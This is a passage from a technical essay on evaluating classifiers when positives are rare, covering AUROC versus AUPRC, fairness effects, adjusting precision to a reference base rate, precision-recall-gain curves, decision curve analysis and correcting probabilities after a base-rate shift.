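McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, explain the disagreement by deriving both areas from the same quantity. Take each positive in turn and set the threshold at its score, so that everything ranked above it is flagged. Then

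AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR/q

where q is the flagged fraction at that threshold. The two formulas differ in the constant 1 − π and in the division by q. A given FPR counts 50 times as much towards AUPRC at a threshold that flags 1% of cases as at one that flags 50%. AUPRC therefore penalises mistakes near the top of the ranking most heavily, and AUROC treats all mistakes equally.

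Suppose a dataset has 100 positives and the top two places hold a negative and then a positive. Swapping them raises the average precision by 0.005. If the tenth positive is in place 100, just below a negative, swapping those two raises it by only 0.00001. Either swap raises AUROC by the same amount. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that a correction higher in the ranking always raises AUPRC more. This is usually true, but it can fail for average precision. If a list has four negatives, then six positives, then a negative and a positive, swapping the last two raises average precision slightly more than swapping the fourth negative with the first positive.

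McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on which mistakes matter most, not on how rare the event is. They recommend AUPRC for tasks such as choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where only the top of the list matters. They recommend AUROC for early cancer screening, where a missed case is worse than a false alarm and the important mistakes are lower in the ranking. They also recommend AUROC for comparing models whose eventual use is unknown.

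A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that claim AUPRC is better than AUROC for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only sources that do not make it. The source most often miscited was a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which argues that precision-recall curves can be more informative but doesn't say that the area under them is the better summary.

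#### When one dataset contains two base rates

AUPRC's emphasis on the top of the ranking can also affect fairness. If one group has a higher base rate than another, a good model will give its members higher scores, so they will fill most of the top places, where correcting mistakes raises AUPRC most. McDermott and colleagues prove a version of this for a model whose probabilities are accurate in the group with the lower base rate. As that group's base rate approaches zero, the single correction that most improves AUPRC is almost certainly within the other group.

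They tested the idea on simulated data with two groups, one with a base rate of 5% and the other 1%, starting from an AUROC of about 0.85. In one experiment, they corrected the single mistake that most improved the chosen measure at each of 50 steps. In another, they tried 15 random changes to the ranking at each of 25 steps and kept the best one. When they selected by AUROC, both groups improved together. When they selected by AUPRC, the 5% group improved much more, and in the second experiment the AUROC of the 1% group fell.

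These simulations were small. The second experiment had 100 people in each group, so a group with a 1% base rate had only one positive case. Results on four real datasets, which included income and hospital records, were weaker. They were mixed where the two groups had similar base rates, but AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group where the difference was larger. The size of the effect was strongly correlated with the gap in base rates (0.905), but no dataset had a gap as wide as the fivefold one in the simulations.

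#### Where the dispute stands

*Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (2026) compares measures on fraud, protein and ozone datasets with base rates of 0.17%, 1.35% and 2.9%. It finds that AUROC is high even for weak models. It recommends relying mainly on F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between predicted and actual labels.

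The complaint about AUROC is reasonable for choosing among models on one dataset, where scores between 0.96 and 0.99 are hard to tell apart. But the recommended measures, F2 and the Matthews coefficient, don't help across datasets because they change with the share of positives. Saito and Rehmsmeier calculated both for a classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%. When the share of positives fell from a half to a quarter, F2 fell from 0.60 to 0.52 and the Matthews coefficient from 0.20 to 0.17.

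Some recent medical studies report both areas and use them for different purposes, which is sensible because average precision describes the top of the ranking and AUROC is better suited to comparisons across base rates. Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, looks for a rare heart condition in two collections of electrocardiograms, with base rates of 0.32% and 0.16%. Altman chooses between models by average precision because a screening tool acts on the highest-ranked cases, but says that average precision is not comparable between the two collections and also reports AUROC. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses AUROC to compare different complications, and average precision to show how many of the highest-ranked patients have each one.

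### A cancer test at two base rates

The RARE25 challenge, a 2025 medical imaging competition, shows how the same systems perform at two base rates. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The task was to spot early cancerous changes in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet that raises the risk of cancer. Patients are examined regularly, and very few of the images show anything dangerous.

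Eleven teams submitted systems. The hidden test set had 23,176 images without cancerous changes and 3,232 with them, a base rate of 12%. To imitate routine practice, the organisers also drew 1,000 samples, each containing all the negatives but only one positive for every hundred negatives.

They reported AUROC, AUPRC and precision at 90% recall, and based the ranking on the last. They reasoned that a surveillance programme has to catch nearly all cancers, and that neither AUROC nor AUPRC shows how many false alarms a doctor would face. Precision at 90% recall shows this directly when it is measured at a realistic base rate.

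| | All test images (12% positive) | Samples with 1% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Best precision at 90% recall | 32.0% (team IMSY) | 3.5% (team IMSY) |
| Lift at that point | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Highest AUPRC | 0.822 (team IMSY) | 0.532 (team UT) |

At the realistic base rate, even the winning system would raise about 28 false alarms for every positive image it found. The formula for precision predicts almost exactly this drop. A precision of 32.0% at the higher base rate implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, which gives a precision of 3.3% at the lower one. Judged by lift alone, the system would seem to do better at the lower base rate, where it is much less useful.

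The AUPRC row is a real example of the reversal that Brabec and colleagues describe. IMSY had the highest AUPRC on the full set but not at the lower base rate, although neither its system nor the negatives had changed. The random draw of positives is unlikely to explain this, because three other teams had the highest AUPRC in 99.6% of the samples, leaving IMSY with at most 0.4%. IMSY had the highest precision at 90% recall in 60% of the samples.

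### What a curve supports when its base rate is stated

Within one test set, the safest way to compare classifiers is at the same level of recall. The classifier with the higher precision at that recall must have the lower FPR, so it would also have the higher precision at any other base rate. This is why IMSY could lead at 90% recall on both versions of the RARE25 test while losing its lead in AUPRC. AUPRC and F1 can change the order because they combine results at different levels of recall, and the base rate affects how much each level counts. A lead in either metric is evidence only for populations with a similar base rate, unless one classifier's precision-recall curve is above the other's throughout.

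The heights of two precision-recall curves are not directly comparable when the datasets have different base rates, but they can still be informative. At the same recall, precision favours the dataset with the higher base rate, while lift favours the one with the lower base rate. If a classifier that beats chance has both higher precision and higher lift than the other, it has the lower false positive rate and is better at that recall.

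Precision and lift often disagree about which classifier is better. Suppose two classifiers both have 80% recall. The first has a precision of 30% on a dataset with 1% positives, a lift of 30. The second has a precision of 60% on a dataset with 10% positives, a lift of 6. In 100,000 cases, the first would find 800 positives and raise about 1,870 false alarms among 99,000 negatives, a false positive rate (FPR) of 1.9%. The second would find 8,000 positives and raise about 5,330 false alarms among 90,000 negatives, an FPR of 5.9%, so the first is better. But if the second classifier's precision were 90%, its FPR would be only 1.0% and it would be better, even though its lift would be only 9. In both versions, the second classifier has higher precision and the first has higher lift, so the base rates are needed to tell which is better.

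## How can scores be compared at a common base rate?

Anyone who knows the base rates of two test sets can correct for the difference by calculating the precision each classifier would have had if both sets had contained the same share of positives. This is the classifier's adjusted precision, and the shared base rate is the reference base rate, π₀.

### Adjusting precision step by step

1. For each dataset, calculate the classifier's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR).
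2. Choose one reference base rate, π₀, for all the datasets.
3. Calculate adjusted precision = π₀·TPR / (π₀·TPR + (1 − π₀)·FPR).

The last step is to apply the usual precision formula with π₀ in place of the dataset's own base rate. Classifier A from the earlier tables (LR 80) had a lift of 9.0 on a dataset with 10% positives, while the weaker classifier B (LR 16) had a lift of 15.8 on one with 0.1%. At a reference base rate of 1%, their adjusted precisions are 44.7% and 13.9%, which correctly ranks A above B. Testing either classifier on a different dataset would give the same adjusted precision as long as its TPR and FPR didn't change.

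Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, write the formula in terms of counts. They leave the hits alone and multiply the false alarms by a weight:

adjusted precision = hits / (hits + w × false alarms), where w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

The weight is the factor by which the number of negatives per positive would change. A dataset with 10% positives has 9 negatives for each positive, and one with 1% has 99, so each false alarm counts as 11. For 100,000 cases, the calculation is:

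| Classifier | Base rate in test | Hits | False alarms | Weight | Weighted false alarms | Adjusted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 8,000 | 900 | 11 | 9,900 | 44.7% |
| B | 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 0.099 | 495 | 13.9% |

Readers can make the same adjustment to a published result that gives only precision and the base rate. A's precision of 89.9% corresponds to odds of 8.89, and its base rate of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.111. Dividing the precision odds by the base-rate odds gives the likelihood ratio, 80. Multiplying 80 by the odds of the reference base rate (1 to 99) gives odds of 0.81, or a precision of 44.7%. If a paper gives lift instead of precision, multiplying the lift by the paper's base rate gives the precision.

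Siblini and colleagues call the result "calibrated precision", although it does not measure whether a model's probabilities are accurate. They also combine it with recall, which needs no adjustment, to calculate an adjusted F1 score. Applying the formula at every threshold produces an adjusted precision-recall curve, and the area under that curve is an adjusted AUPRC.

Adjusting a published AUPRC to a different base rate requires the curve it was computed from. The two rankings from the last section had almost the same AUPRC at a base rate of 10% (0.250 and 0.256), but 0.030 and 0.047 at 1%. No formula could get both 1% values from the 10% values and the base rates alone.

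Adjusted precision keeps the same threshold when the base rate changes, but a rule such as "flag the top 1%" would move the threshold. For the invented ranking with FPR = TPR², the top 1% of a dataset with 10% positives has a precision of 1.55% when adjusted to a reference base rate of 0.1%. The top 1% of a dataset that actually had 0.1% positives would have a precision of only 1.0%. To compare lists of the same relative length, the analyst has to reweight the negatives first and then find the new cut-off.

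### Tests of the formula

Siblini and colleagues tested the adjustment on simulated data with a single feature. The feature followed a bell curve centred on 2 for positives and 1.8 for negatives, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. They generated a million cases at each of several base rates from 50% down to 0.1%, scored the best possible model each time, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Ordinary F1 and AUPRC changed greatly with the base rate, while the versions adjusted to 50% stayed almost constant.

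The two bell curves overlap so much that even the best model has an AUROC of only about 0.56. The ordinary scores therefore changed mostly because the score for guessing changed. In a second simulation, the researchers also varied the quality of the model. They moved the bell curves closer together, making the task steadily harder, and chose a base rate at random each time. The adjusted scores fell smoothly, but the ordinary ones jumped up and down with the base rate.

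These results follow from the algebra because the simulated positives and negatives kept the same characteristics throughout. A more practical test used real credit card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. An older way to reach a chosen base rate is to discard randomly selected cases, calculate the score on the rest, and average over many repetitions. Siblini and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each of several reference base rates, and the average AUPRC was very close to the value their formula gave.

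Any single random selection can be far from that average. Brabec and colleagues used a standard image-recognition network to find agamas, a kind of lizard, in a collection where 0.1% of the images showed one. They wanted the precision-recall curve at a base rate of 1%. They created 30 sets with that base rate by discarding negatives, and the curves differed considerably even though each set had 5,000 images. The formula gave one curve based on all the images. They recommend keeping every case and adjusting the score rather than building a test set with the desired base rate, which is common practice.

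The lightning forecasts discussed earlier are another test on real data. Cavaiola and colleagues evaluated their model, FlashNet, on the full data for 2021, in which lightning struck in 0.9% of cases, and on a balanced subset. For forecasts up to a day ahead, its AUPRC was 0.18 on the full data and 0.93 on the subset. The ratios of AUPRC to base rate are about 20 and 1.9, so they rank the two results in the opposite order. When the researchers converted the precision-recall curve for the full data to the subset's base rate, it almost coincided with the subset's own curve. The same happened for 2019 and 2020.

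### Choosing the reference base rate

At fixed thresholds, the classifier with the higher likelihood ratio has the higher adjusted precision for every choice of π₀. But the choice of π₀ can change which of two classifiers scores higher on adjusted F1 or adjusted AUPRC, just as the real base rate can change which scores higher on the ordinary versions.

For example, classifier C from the last section has a higher adjusted F1 than classifier D at a reference base rate of 50%, but a lower one at 1%. After adjustment, the result no longer depends on which dataset each classifier was tested on, but someone still has to decide which base rate matters, and authors could choose the one that favours their own method.

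Siblini and colleagues measured how much the choice of score matters using about 600 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks. For each dataset, they ranked 30 models by ten different scores and calculated how well the rankings agreed. Most of the datasets were fairly balanced, and on those the average rank correlation was at least 0.81 for every pair of scores. On the four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, many scores disagreed about which models were best.

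On those four datasets, scores adjusted to 50% ranked models more like AUROC than like the original F1 or AUPRC. Four datasets is a small sample, but the formula explains the result. If 1% of cases are positive, adjusting to 50% makes each false alarm count about a hundredth as much as a hit. The adjusted score therefore gives little weight to the false alarms that led people to prefer precision to AUROC.

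*Mind your prevalence!*, a paper on comparing scores across datasets, recommends 50% as the standard reference base rate. It points out that any score calculated from a confusion table can be written in terms of TPR, FPR and the base rate, so any such score can be adjusted by replacing the dataset's base rate with the reference. Balanced accuracy, for example, is ordinary accuracy adjusted to a base rate of 50%. The paper adjusts the Matthews correlation coefficient in the same way.

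Fixing the reference base rate at 50% prevents authors from choosing a convenient one, but 50% is a poor choice for rare events because differences in false alarms have little effect on scores when the base rate is high. A and B have Matthews coefficients of 0.80 and 0.76 at a reference base rate of 50%, but 0.24 and 0.11 at 0.1%.

Siblini and colleagues suggest choosing π₀ to suit the purpose:

- To compare groups of patients, use the average base rate across the groups.
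- To monitor a system over time, use a realistic value such as its historical average.
- To guarantee performance to a client, agree on a value with the client beforehand.
- To prepare for deployment, use the lowest base rate that seems likely, which gives the worst case for precision.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat π₀ as a setting to tune. They study features, which are recurring patterns in a language model's internal activity, and try to identify the topic each one represents. They run the model on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and use adjusted F1 to measure how well a feature's activity matches each tag users gave the posts. Some tags are much more common than others, so ordinary F1 scores would not be comparable across tags.

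A reference base rate (π₀) of 50% worked badly, and 0.1% was chosen after several rounds of tuning. The suggested explanation is that users often leave out the tags for secondary topics. A feature for Europe may respond to a post that mentions Europe only in passing, which counts as a false alarm if the post has no Europe tag. A low π₀ gives false alarms more weight, which favours a high threshold that only posts mainly about the topic will pass.

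Adjusted F1 was very noisy for tags with few posts, so Jørgensen and Hansen ignored tags with fewer than 50. With that minimum, ordinary F1 also seemed to work well. They suspect that ordinary F1 did poorly in earlier trials because the minimum was only 20 posts, so it is unclear how much the adjustment helped.

### Showing a range of base rates

A graph avoids having to choose a single π₀. Brabec and colleagues plot a classifier's precision against the base rate, using a logarithmic scale so that 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% are equally spaced. Their example has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0.1%. The formula gives these values:

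| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 85.8% |
| 0.1% | 37.5% |
| 0.01% | 5.7% |

A security team could look up its own base rate on the curve to see whether the classifier would be usable. The curve crosses 50% where the number of negatives per positive equals the likelihood ratio, because hits and false alarms are then equally numerous. This happens at a base rate of about 0.17% for this classifier, 1.2% for A and 5.9% for B. A classifier with a higher likelihood ratio stays precise at lower base rates.

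Each curve describes only one threshold and doesn't show recall. Brabec and colleagues therefore also recommend plotting F1 and AUPRC against the base rate, with the test set's own base rate marked on the axis. If two classifiers' curves cross, readers can see which is better at their own population's base rate.

### Early uses of a fixed base rate

Computer vision researchers were using a fixed reference several years before Siblini and colleagues published their formula. In *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012) wanted to know which objects are hardest to find in photographs. They used PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object categories, in which people are far more common than cows.

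Nobody can count the negatives in this task, because a program could draw a box almost anywhere in a picture. Hoiem and colleagues instead kept the number of false detections and replaced the number of real objects in each category with a constant, about 743, which was roughly the average. This is reasonable because the programs search the same photographs for every category. They applied it to two well-known detectors:

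| Detector | Category | Objects | Average precision | Adjusted average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felzenszwalb | Person | 4,528 | 0.410 | 0.214 |
| Felzenszwalb | Cow | 244 | 0.214 | 0.311 |
| Vedaldi | Person | 4,528 | 0.200 | 0.073 |
| Vedaldi | Cow | 244 | 0.312 | 0.418 |

Before the adjustment, the Felzenszwalb detector seemed almost twice as good at finding people as at finding cows, but after it, the detector was clearly better at finding cows. The Vedaldi detector was clearly better at finding cows both before and after the adjustment.

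The organisers of the benchmark later adopted the method. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues ranked the 20 categories by the best average precision that any entrant achieved in 2012. In the task of deciding whether a photograph contained a given kind of object, the person category ranked second before they adjusted the scores to the average base rate and 13th afterwards. In the task of locating each object, it fell from tenth to 18th. They concluded that the unadjusted scores had made people seem easier to recognise than they were.

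Dividing by the score of random guessing would have overcorrected. In the training and validation images, 35% of photographs contain a person and 2.6% contain a cow. If the proportions were similar in the test images, the best average precision for people, 95%, would be only 2.7 times the chance level, and a perfect score would be 2.8 times. The ratio for people would be by far the lowest of the 20 categories, although the person category ranks second by raw score and 13th at a common base rate.

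In *CoCoScore*, Junge and Jensen (2019) used the same adjustment for a program that searches scientific papers for related pairs, such as a gene and a disease. In their eight datasets, between 2.9% and 32.6% of pairs were truly related. They adjusted every AUPRC to a base rate of 10%, which they considered realistic for this kind of data, so random guessing has an expected score of about 0.10 on all eight.

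### Measures that do not contain the base rate

Some measures, such as the likelihood ratio, need no reference base rate because they are calculated only from TPR and FPR. The likelihood ratio can be very high for a classifier that flags only a few obvious cases, so it is best to compare likelihood ratios at the same recall.

Another option is to fix the false positive rate and compare the true positive rate. *Hybrid PCA-Based and Machine Learning Approaches for Signal-Based Interference Detection* does this for applications with strict limits on false alarms. It sets the threshold on separate calibration data so that at most 1% of negatives raise an alarm, then reports the share of positives detected in the test data.

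As with partial AUROC, the limit on FPR has to suit the task. At a base rate of 0.1%, an FPR of 1% means about ten false alarms for every positive in the data, so even a classifier that caught all the positives would have a precision of only 9%.

AUROC covers all thresholds and does not depend on the base rate, but it gives little weight to the top of a ranking, as the last section explained.

AUROC can also miss differences that arise when the same threshold is used for everyone. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) present *meval*, software for checking whether medical models work equally well for different groups of patients. In a test on images of skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between groups, but AUROC did not. The accuracy differences seemed to come mainly from different base rates.

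In their second test, the model had to recognise chest X-rays with no sign of disease. AUROC again did not differ significantly between racial groups, but this time specificity (one minus FPR) did, which the base rate alone cannot cause. The ROC curves for white and Black patients were similar, so the model ranked images about equally well in both groups, but the same threshold corresponded to different points on the curves and so produced a different mix of false positives and false negatives for each group.

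### Rescaling precision

Another possible repair is to rescale precision with Zimek's formula, (score − π) / (1 − π), which puts random guessing at 0 and perfection at 1. At a fixed threshold, this fails in the opposite direction to lift:

| Classifier | Base rate | Lift | Rescaled precision | Precision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 8.99 | 0.89 | 0.9875 |
| A | 0.1% | 74.1 | 0.07 | 0.9875 |
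| B | 10% | 6.40 | 0.60 | 0.9375 |
| B | 0.1% | 15.8 | 0.01 | 0.9375 |

If one team tested A at a base rate of 0.1% and another tested B at 10%, A's rescaled score would be 0.07 and B's would be 0.60, so B would wrongly appear much better.

The last column comes from Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*. They argue that a linear scale is wrong for precision and divide the rescaled value by precision once more:

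precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

The extra division works because it measures the number of cases someone has to check for each positive found, which is one divided by precision. At a base rate of 0.1%, random guessing requires 1,000 checks per positive, and a perfect classifier requires one. A requires about 13.5, so it saves 986.5 of the 999 checks that could be saved, or 98.75%. At a base rate of 10%, guessing requires 10 checks and A requires 1.11, so A again saves 98.75% of the checks that could be saved.

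Williams showed that precision gain simplifies to 1 − FPR/TPR, which contains no base rate. This equals 1 − 1/LR, so precision gain ranks classifiers in the same order as the likelihood ratio. However, its scale makes good classifiers look more alike than they are. A scores 0.9875 and B scores 0.9375, even though B raises five times as many false alarms.

#### Why the area under the gain curve still changes

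Flach and Kull transform recall in the same way and plot precision gain against recall gain. They recommend replacing AUPRC with the area under this curve, AUPRG. They were mainly concerned with choosing between models on one dataset. They show that AUPRG is directly related to the average F1 score over a range of thresholds, once F1 is rescaled in the same way, whereas AUPRC can favour a model with a lower average F1.

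In a comparison of 30 models on each of 886 OpenML tasks, the model with the highest AUPRC was not the one with the highest AUPRG in 24% of tasks. In one task, logistic regression had a higher AUPRC than AdaBoost (0.773 against 0.724), but AdaBoost had a higher AUPRG (0.714 against 0.687). AdaBoost did poorly at the very top of its ranking, where recall is below the base rate, and AUPRG excludes that part of the curve.

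Recall gain does depend on the base rate:

recall gain = 1 − (π / (1 − π)) × (1 − TPR) / TPR

Recall does not change with the base rate, so converting it to recall gain introduces a dependence on the base rate. A recall of 10% becomes a recall gain of 0 when 10% of cases are positive, 0.91 when 1% are, and 0.99 when 0.1% are. At a base rate of 0.1%, recalls from 10% to 100% all fall in the last hundredth of the horizontal axis.

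Integrating the curves for two of the earlier invented rankings shows the effect on the area:

| Base rate | AUPRG, worse ranking (FPR = TPR²) | AUPRG, better ranking (FPR = TPR³) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.993 | 0.999 |

Both rankings approach a perfect AUPRG as the event becomes rarer. The worse ranking scores 0.95 on a dataset with 1% positives, while the better one scores 0.90 on a dataset with 10%, so AUPRG, like lift, can favor the worse ranking when its positives are rarer. Siblini and colleagues found that gains crowd near 1 in fraud data with 0.3% positives, and called the area under the gain curve "hardly usable" in such extreme cases.

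Small samples can also leave much of the recall-gain axis without data. With 100 positives among 100,000 cases, finding the first positive gives a recall of 1%, which is a recall gain of 0.90. If that positive is at the top of the ranking, there are no data for recall gains between 0 and 0.90. Sutariya and Petersen found that AUPRG can be undefined for this reason, and their software offers a partial area that starts further along the curve.

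The base-rate problem can be fixed the same way as for AUPRC. Siblini and colleagues replace the dataset's base rate π with the reference base rate π₀ in the formula for recall gain. Precision gain needs no change, because it stays the same when precision is adjusted to a different base rate.

### The cost of removing the base rate

A score that stays the same at every base rate cannot show how many false alarms people will have to handle. A's likelihood ratio is 80 both at a base rate where it raises about one false alarm for every nine hits and at one where it raises 12 for every hit. Precision adjusted to a reference base rate of 1% doesn't show the workload at other base rates either. A's adjusted precision is 44.7%, but its real precision at a base rate of 0.1% is 7.4%.

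Siblini and colleagues propose guarantees based on adjusted precision. A fraud-detection company that offers one isn't responsible for changes in the amount of fraud, which it can't control. But if fraud becomes rarer, the client's staff will spend more of their time on false alarms while the guaranteed figure stays the same. The client still needs to know the real precision to decide how many people to employ.

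Siblini and colleagues recommend monitoring a system with both adjusted and ordinary scores. In their example, a fraud detector's AUPRC fell over time while fraud also became less common, so it was impossible to tell from AUPRC alone whether the detector had become worse.

Suppose a detector's precision falls from 50% to 35% while the share of fraudulent transactions falls from 1% to 0.5%, and its recall does not change. Adjusting the second precision to a base rate of 1% gives 52%, so the detector is about as good as before. Its lift rises from 50 to 70 mostly because fraud is rarer. Retraining the detector to restore its old performance would probably achieve little, but 65% of its alerts are now false, so the company may want to raise the threshold to reduce false alarms.

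## What do calibrated probabilities add?

Precision describes a whole batch of flagged cases. If 35% of a fraud detector's alerts are correct, its users know how many false alarms to expect, but not which alerts to check first or where to stop. They can decide both if they have a calibrated probability of fraud for each transaction. Calibrated means that, for example, about 10% of the transactions given a 10% probability turn out to be fraudulent.

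### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose that acting on a positive gains P and acting on a negative loses L. For a case with probability p, acting is worthwhile on average if p·P is greater than (1 − p)·L. *Decision curve analysis revisited* rearranges this into a threshold:

act if p > L / (L + P)

If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The base rate does not appear in the rule because p already reflects it. Two hospitals that weigh the errors the same way should use the same threshold, even if the disease is ten times as common at one of them.

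The costs can also differ from case to case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that approves or refuses credit card transactions. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 transaction if the probability of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 transaction if it is above 3.8%. As Elkan points out, it can be rational to refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate. A score that only ranks transactions by suspicion is not enough for these decisions, because the bank needs a probability to compare with each threshold.

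### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used the threshold to put hits and false alarms on one scale. For N cases and a threshold t,

net benefit = hits/N − (false alarms/N) × t/(1 − t)

The last factor is the number of hits that one false alarm cancels out. At a threshold of 10%, it is 1/9.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a blood test for men who may need a prostate biopsy. High-grade cancer is present in 10% of the men, and the test has a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 10%. Among 1,000 men, it finds 40 of the 100 cancers and leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies. For a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer, the threshold is 10%, so the 90 unnecessary biopsies offset ten of the cancers found. The net benefit is 30 per 1,000 men, or 0.03. Biopsying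 everyone would find all 100 cancers but lead to 900 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of zero, the same as biopsying no one.

Following the test is the best of these three policies for any threshold between 6.9% and 30.8%. The upper limit is the test's precision, so a doctor who requires a higher risk than that wouldn't biopsy even the men who test positive. The lower limit is the share of men with a negative result who have cancer, so a doctor with a lower threshold would also biopsy the men who test negative.

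If only 1% of the men had cancer and the test's TPR and FPR stayed the same, its lift would rise from 3.1 to 3.9. But per 1,000 men, the test would find 4 cancers and lead to 99 unnecessary biopsies. At the same 10% threshold, the net benefit would be −7 per 1,000, so this doctor would do better to biopsy no one.

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, applied the method to 740 men who had a biopsy because of a raised blood marker. About 26% had cancer. At a threshold of 15%, a statistical model had a net benefit of 0.159, compared with about 0.129 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to finding three more cancers per 100 men, or to avoiding 17 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any cancers. The model's figure is slightly too high because the researchers calculated it from the same men they used to fit the model.

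Net benefit is useful for choosing between policies in one population, but not for ranking models from different populations, because a perfect model's net benefit equals the base rate.

The calculation also depends on calibration, which ranking measures ignore. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg consider dividing all of a model's risks by ten. AUROC, AUPRC and the lift among the top-ranked cases would not change, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and would probably decline the biopsy. Real models can also rank patients better but be less well calibrated. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* mentions two prostate cancer models with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.61, and the one with the higher AUROC was somewhat miscalibrated. Net benefit shows whether that miscalibration or the other model's weaker ranking matters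 more at a given threshold.

### Moving a probability to a new base rate

A probability that is calibrated in one population will be wrong in another with a different base rate. The correction multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of new base rate / odds of old base rate)

Suppose a model calibrated where 10% of cases are positive forecasts a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The base-rate odds are 1 to 9 in that population and 1 to 99 in a new one with 1% positives, so the correction divides the forecast's odds by 11. The corrected odds are 1 to 11, a probability of 8.3%. The same calculation gives adjusted precision when applied to a group of flagged cases instead of a single case.

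| Forecast at a 10% base rate | Correct forecast at 1% | Forecast divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 5% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 99% | 90% | 9.9% |

The last column shows the result of assuming that a case that was nine times as risky as average will remain so. This repeats the mistake of treating lift as a fixed property of a classifier, and it causes the largest errors in the highest forecasts.

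The correction keeps the cases in the same order, but it can change which ones a user should act on. With a threshold of 20%, a forecast of 50% justified action in the old population, but the corrected forecast of 8.3% does not. A user would have to raise the threshold to 73% to make the same decisions with uncorrected forecasts as with corrected ones.

Elkan proves the rule under the same assumption as the formula for lift, that only the base rate changes. The rule is especially useful for rare events because people often train models on artificially balanced data. Elkan advises against this practice for two common types of model, arguing that changing the balance has little effect on what they learn. It is better to train on the data as they are and choose the threshold from the costs.

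#### When nobody knows the new base rate

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate the new base rate from unlabelled data, meaning cases whose outcomes are still unknown. Their procedure is a form of the EM algorithm, a general method for fitting models to incomplete data:

1. Start with the base rate of the training data.
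2. Use the current base rate to correct the forecast for every new case.
3. Average the corrected forecasts, and take the result as the new base rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose classifier A from the earlier tables (TPR 0.80, FPR 0.01) was trained on balanced data. On that data, its calibrated probability of a positive is 98.8% for flagged cases and 16.8% for the rest. In a new population with 1% positives, it flags 1.79% of cases. The estimated base rate starts at 50%, falls to 18%, 5.9%, 2.7% and 1.8%, and settles at the correct 1%.

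An older method uses the confusion table. The flagged fraction q equals π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, so

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For A, this is (0.0179 − 0.01)/0.79, which is again 1%.

Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. When the true base rate of the test data was 10%, their method estimated 14.7% on average and the older one 18.1%. Correcting the forecasts with their method's estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% reached with the true base rate. On three medical datasets with a true base rate of 20%, their method's estimates were between 18.0% and 24.8%, and accuracy improved each time. It rose from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, but only from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer.

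None of these tests involved a rare event. An error of almost five percentage points is tolerable when the true base rate is 10%, but it would make the estimate useless when the base rate is 0.1%. With the confusion-table formula, even a small unnoticed change in the FPR matters when events are rare. If the true base rate were 0.1% and A's FPR had risen unnoticed from 1% to 1.1%, the formula would give 0.23%, more than twice the correct value.

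*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that researchers still regard these two approaches as the state of the art for correcting a classifier after training. It adds that the EM method is sure to find the true base rate only if the classifier is completely calibrated. Saerens and colleagues also recommend a statistical test of whether the base rate has changed, because unnecessary corrections made forecasts slightly worse.

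### Scoring the probabilities themselves

The two most common scores for probability forecasts give each case a penalty and average the penalties, so lower is better. For a forecast f,

- the Brier score is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it does not;
- the logarithmic score is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true probability is p, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is

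p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

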